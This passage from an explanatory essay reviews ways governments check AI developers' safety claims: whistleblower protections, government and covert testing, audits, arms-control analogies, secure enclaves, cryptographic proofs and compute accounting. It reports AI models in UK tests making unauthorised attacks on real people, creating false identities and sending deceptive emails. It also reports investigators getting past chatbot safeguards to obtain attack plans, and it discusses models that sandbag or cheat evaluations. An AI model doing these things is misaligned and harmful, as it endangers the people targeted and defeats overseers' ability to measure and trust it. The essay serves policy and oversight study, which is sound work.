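SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

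These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who saw the record of the Medicare breach in August might not have had such a job, and the breach probably didn't amount to a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law could still have protected her if she reasonably believed the hack was illegal, but she would have needed legal advice to know that. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

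Legal protection also can't remove every risk of speaking up. An employee who wins her case may still lose the trust of colleagues or find it hard to get another job in a small industry. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to report only some of the misleading statements they see, and they can't report an incident that nobody at the company has noticed.

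## How governments can check what they are told

A government that doesn't want to depend on whistleblowers can test a model itself, have outsiders test it, or pose as an ordinary customer. The value of each check depends on what the tester can see, how much influence the developer has over the testing, and whether the tester can publish unfavorable results.

| Check | Access | Independence from the developer | Power to publish |
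|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced | Government staff, but developers can refuse to take part | Has stopped publishing |
| UK AISI | Unreleased models and safeguards; can switch off some filters | Government staff, but developers can refuse to take part | Publishes results for named models |
| Covert tests by Congress's watchdog | Whatever a paying customer gets | High, because developers don't know about the tests | Publishes, but withholds methods and which model did what |
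| Evaluators embedded in a company | Possibly internal models and test logs | Weak if the company can end the arrangement | Depends on the contract |
| Compulsory audits | Depends on the law | Weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Depends on the law |

### What government testers receive

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

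Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its staff can test them in classified settings. In the invented case of the model that scored 12, the agency could have tested a version without safeguards to learn how much of the low score came from refusals. It would still have needed the normal version to learn whether customers could get the model to use the skill.

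The announcement doesn't mention training records, or any right to test the strongest model a company uses internally. A tester may also receive an unfinished model. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of models along with "select evaluation results". An early version gives testers more time, but later training can add skills they never see.

An earlier draft of the June 2026 executive order set early access at 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is enough to run a fixed set of exercises many times, but it may be too short to look for hidden skills. Researchers spent 160 hours, about a month's work for one person, checking five prepared models for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and they misjudged most of the models.

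CAISI is weakest on publication. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that a week after CAISI announced the May agreements, the Commerce Department's page about them had disappeared. The department didn't immediately explain why. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI no longer published its safety findings, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

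In a two-day exercise that NIST helped run in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get round the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never released the results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the study who claim that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. But a former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden.

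An agency could publish the model's name, the type of test and the result while withholding any method that might help attackers. If it publishes nothing, a developer loses less when its model does badly on the test.

### UK AISI's deeper access

The British institute's access appears deeper, at least for some developers. OpenAI has given it prototype safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. The institute could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor OpenAI's systems for misuse, which helped it find weaknesses faster. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic gave British and American testers access to a classifier that screens for attempts to defeat the company's safeguards.

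UK AISI also publishes unwelcome results about named models. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is some evidence that the institute isn't protecting the companies that give it access, although outsiders can't see what it chose not to publish. No British law obliges developers to submit their models, so the institute has to weigh each harsh report against the risk of losing access to the next model.

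Deep access can also make a test dangerous. In July 2026 the institute ran hacking tests with the developers' filters off and internet access allowed, to find out what the models could do. AISI reports that on 28 July its monitoring system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. It later documented 19 actions against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and that the actions included creating false identities and sending deceptive emails.

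The institute responded by restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent as it works. These controls are sensible, but testing a model without internet access may understate what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. Developers now have a legitimate reason to refuse such requests, which they could also use to hide problems.

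### The covert chatbot tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. In spring 2026 its staff tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan terrorist attacks. They asked two, chosen at random, for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026).

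All four chatbots blocked some requests, but the investigators got round each one's safeguards in less than 12 hours. The GAO then consulted experts and visited sites, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions that the plans also contained inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event.

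Anthropic objected that the GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with other sources, such as an ordinary web search, so it couldn't say how much they had helped. This seems the most serious criticism because, as with Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, a successful jailbreak matters much more if it gives an attacker something new. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its study's scope.

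OpenAI complained that the GAO's report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators added. The investigators did use outside sources and their own experience, so a viable plan doesn't prove that a chatbot could have guided a novice to it. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The GAO had withheld its prompts and methods for safety reasons, and it didn't specify in its detailed findings which chatbot had produced which plan.

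FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company verified this result. Resending the same requests also has the same weakness as repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test, because an attacker who met a refusal would try something else.

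The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the chatbots. Its tests found weaknesses but didn't show that anyone had misreported. Getting past a safeguard once is enough to disprove a claim that it always holds, but the companies don't appear to have made that claim, and Anthropic told the GAO that it assumes any single protection can fail.

Covert tests are good at showing what a determined customer could do on a given day, because the developer can't prepare for them. They can't show what a model could do without its filters, or what an unreleased model can do. They can also be slow. By the time the GAO published its findings on 18 November, the companies had newer models. Even so, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, said she would hold early hearings on AI risks when she took over the Senate's homeland security committee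 in January.

### Embedded evaluators and audits

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see things that a visiting tester can't, such as how many evaluations a company ran, which results it left out, and whether it has a stronger model than the one it gave the government. In the invented case, someone with access to the test logs could have checked whether the company ever saw a score of 55.

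How much an embedded evaluator helps a government depends on the terms it works under. AP notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A confidentiality agreement can also give the company a say in what evaluators publish, as METR's agreement did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. An embedded evaluator would be more useful to a government if its contract let it report directly to an agency and say publicly when the company had refused a request. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also start to share the staff's assumptions, which a contract can do little to prevent.

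Illinois has made audits mandatory, while California has chosen a registry of auditors. A registry makes it easier to see who offers audits and to track complaints, but it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor or ensure that auditors are competent. Mandatory audits prevent developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but a developer that can still choose and pay its auditor has the same power over that auditor as the factories in Gujarat had over theirs.

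An audit's scope matters as much as who conducts it. Suppose an auditor checks only whether the invented company followed its own safety policy. The company passes because the policy required no extra precautions for the recorded score of 12. The auditor would need to test the model again, or have a duty to question how the company tested it, to discover the score of 55.

### Why states resist inspection

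A government can order a domestic company to open its records, but it can inspect a foreign state only with that state's consent. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often refuse because an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

Suppose a state will sign an arms agreement only if inspections would catch a cheating rival at least 60% of the time. Suppose also that the rival will accept inspections only if they raise an attacker's chance of success by no more than 10 percentage points. The figures are illustrative.

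| Inspection method | Chance of catching a violation | Increase in an attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 2 points |
| Visits to agreed sites | 65% | 8 points |
| Visits anywhere | 90% | 25 points |

Visits to agreed sites satisfy both states, so an agreement is possible. If those visits raised the attacker's chances by 15 points instead of 8, no method would satisfy both, and the states would keep arming even though both would prefer a reliable agreement.

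Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's security services, which had hidden weapons work but also kept him alive and in power. In December 1998, soon after the inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed some of the services' sites. The following month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the services. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where he had no weapons to hide.

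In the Cold War, the trade-off is harder to separate from other causes. A state that refuses inspection may fear an attack, but it may also just want the weapons.

### How arms inspectors limited what they saw

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their launchers for long-range missiles and to check each other mainly by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. These promises did little to weaken either country's security, since each could already photograph the other's territory.

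Satellite images showed how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to count every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads as carrying several. This rule counted some single-warhead missiles as carrying several, but neither side had to let the other inspect the inside of its missiles.

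A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25. Because parts of the two missiles looked alike from outside, American inspectors watched the factory's exits for 13 years. They could measure large containers and X-ray some of them, without needing to tour the production lines. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah.

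New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile while the host kept them under covers that hid their design. But good inspection methods aren't enough to keep an agreement working. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

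### What Iraq's secret programme changed

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors mostly checked that countries' declared nuclear material matched their records. They regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had done the checks the rules required, but those checks were not designed to find undeclared work.

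After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reaffirmed its right to request special inspections of undeclared places. It also began collecting dust from surfaces, because tiny particles can reveal unrecorded nuclear work. In 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for other buildings at a site they are already inspecting.

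The protocol also allows *managed access*, which lets a country protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build a bomb. For example, the country might cover a piece of equipment while inspectors take a dust sample beside it. The aim is to give inspectors enough access to detect a violation but not enough to copy or attack the plant, as in the middle row of the table above.

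The new methods still need a country's cooperation. In 1992 samples from North Korea suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had detected a false declaration but could not make North Korea correct it.

AI makes the trade-off between verification and secrecy harder in one respect. An inspector with full access to a model's weights might be able to copy the model, whereas counting missiles doesn't let an inspector take one. Much of the research on AI verification is therefore about how to prove a specific fact about a system without revealing anything else.

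### Audits inside secure hardware

Some computer chips can run a program in a sealed area, called an *enclave*, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip also signs a statement of which program it ran. A developer could load its encrypted model into an enclave, and an agency could load its secret test questions. Only the score would come out, so the agency wouldn't see the model's weights and the developer wouldn't see the questions.

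For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype that tests a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, in this way. The extra computing time can be small. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that turning on the secure mode of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

The method relies on the hardware being secure. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys, which an attacker could use to forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it runs the test in its own building. The agency could keep the machine instead, but then the developer would have to trust the agency not to steal the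 model. A guarded room with both sides present might suit them better.

### Cryptographic proof of a score

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues propose using such proofs for AI test results. For the invented model, the process could work like this:

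1. The developer calculates a short code from the model's weights, called a *commitment*, and sends it to the agency. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later substitute different weights that match it.
2. The agency chooses 100 questions. It does this after receiving the commitment, so the developer can't retrain the model for those questions.
3. The developer runs the model on each question and records the answer.
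4. For each answer, the developer's computer generates a proof that the committed model, given that question and those settings, produces that answer.
5. The agency checks the proofs and marks the answers. If 12 are right, it knows that this model really scored 12.
6. After the release, the agency can ask for a proof on a new question to check that customers are using the model it tested.

With cryptographic proofs, the agency no longer has to trust the developer's records or hardware, but generating the proofs takes far more computing than generating the answers. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported generating a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes in under 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 short answers would take more than ten days.

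Leading models are much larger. If proof time grew in proportion to model size, each proof for a model 100 times as large would take up to 25 hours on the same equipment. Proofs for long hacking exercises, in which a model reads and writes text for hours, would be harder still. More computers could share the work, and the methods will probably improve, but for now these proofs suit short tests of smaller models.

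Methods that need less computation give up some of the secrecy. TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues described in 2025, records small traces of a model's internal calculations as it writes. The traces take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (pieces of words), or about 8 megabytes for a million tokens. A checker can then run the text through a copy of the model and see whether the traces match. Because the checker needs that copy, a developer might allow the check only inside an enclave.

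### Why a proven score can still be too low

The proof in step 5 would be just as valid if the developer had trained the model to fail, or if the team had allowed one attempt per exercise when ten would have raised the score to 55. Cryptography can prove that a calculation happened as described, but not that nobody could get a better result with a different one.

A model that cheats or sandbags in an ordinary test can also do so in a test run inside an enclave, and cheating may be harder to notice if the agency sees only a score. The agency should therefore ask for the full transcripts, even though they reveal more about the model.

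These methods can still help with elicitation if the agency controls it. The agency could choose the instructions, tools and number of attempts, or train the model inside the enclave to bring out hidden skills. The developer would then have to use the agency's methods on the real model. A proof could also cover several approaches, so that the developer couldn't quietly leave out the one with the highest score. The agency would still learn only the best result among the methods it had thought of.

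Proofs are more useful when a company might substitute a different model or invent a number. They would expose a company that measured 55 and reported 12, but they would do little about weak testing or honest mistakes.

### Accounting for computing power

A proof about one model also doesn't show whether the developer has others it never mentioned. Inspectors could look for undisclosed models by counting the developer's chips and checking what they were used for. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which is harder to hide than a file.

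Suppose a company has 10,000 advanced chips, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. It reports 15 million hours of training and 5 million hours of serving customers, so 1.6 million hours are unexplained. The chips may have been idle or broken during those hours. But 1.6 million chip-hours is more than half of what DeepSeek reported for training V3, though chips differ in power, so inspectors would have reason to ask for the records.

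Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check developers' records of their training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a short code derived from the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, read their codes and check that they match the declared runs. They could also repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record was genuine. This can show that a run followed the declared rules without giving inspectors a copy of everything. However, the chips would need suitable security features, and someone would have to keep track of who owns them.

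The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is, as American officials saw again with DeepSeek's efficient R1. A developer can also add a dangerous skill to an existing model with far less computing than the original training took, and a government could easily overlook that computing among the developer's ordinary work.

### How many records inspectors should check

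Inspectors can rarely check everything, but a small random sample can detect widespread falsification. Suppose 5% of a developer's records are false, and checking a false record always exposes it. Each random check then has a 95% chance of finding nothing, and the chance that 45 checks all find nothing is 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. So 45 checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 45 checks work about as well for 100,000 records as for 10,000.

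The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If only 1% of the records are false, inspectors who make 45 checks have a 36% chance of finding one, and they need about 230 checks to reach 90%. If 5% are false but a check detects a false record only half the time, the chance with 45 checks falls to 68%. A developer that wanted to hide one dangerous evaluation would need to falsify only one record, which random sampling would almost certainly miss. Inspectors should therefore check every record of a dangerous-capability test and use sampling only for routine records.

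A developer does more damage by keeping false records out of the set that inspectors sample. Suppose it has 1,000 records, 50 of them false, and removes 40 of the false ones before handing over the rest. Only 10 of the remaining 960 are false, and the chance of finding at least one in 45 checks falls from about 90% to 38%. If it removes all 50, inspectors would find nothing even if they checked all 950 remaining records. The inspectors at Tuwaitha had this problem, because the programme they needed to find wasn't in the records they were checking.

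### Several layers of verification

Counting chips can help inspectors notice missing records, since a hidden training run leaves either unexplained chip hours or unexplained electricity use. But the count wouldn't include smuggled chips in a secret data centre. To find one, governments would need satellite images, chip makers' sales records, intelligence or an informant.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines such methods in six largely independent layers, so that if one fails, another may still detect a violation. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested against attacks.

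Using several layers of checks helps more when the layers are independent. If each of three layers misses half of all violations and their failures are unrelated, a violation will escape all three 12.5% of the time. But if all three cover only declared data centres, they will all miss an undeclared one. In that case, a single source who knew about the undeclared data centre would help more than a fourth monitor at the declared sites.
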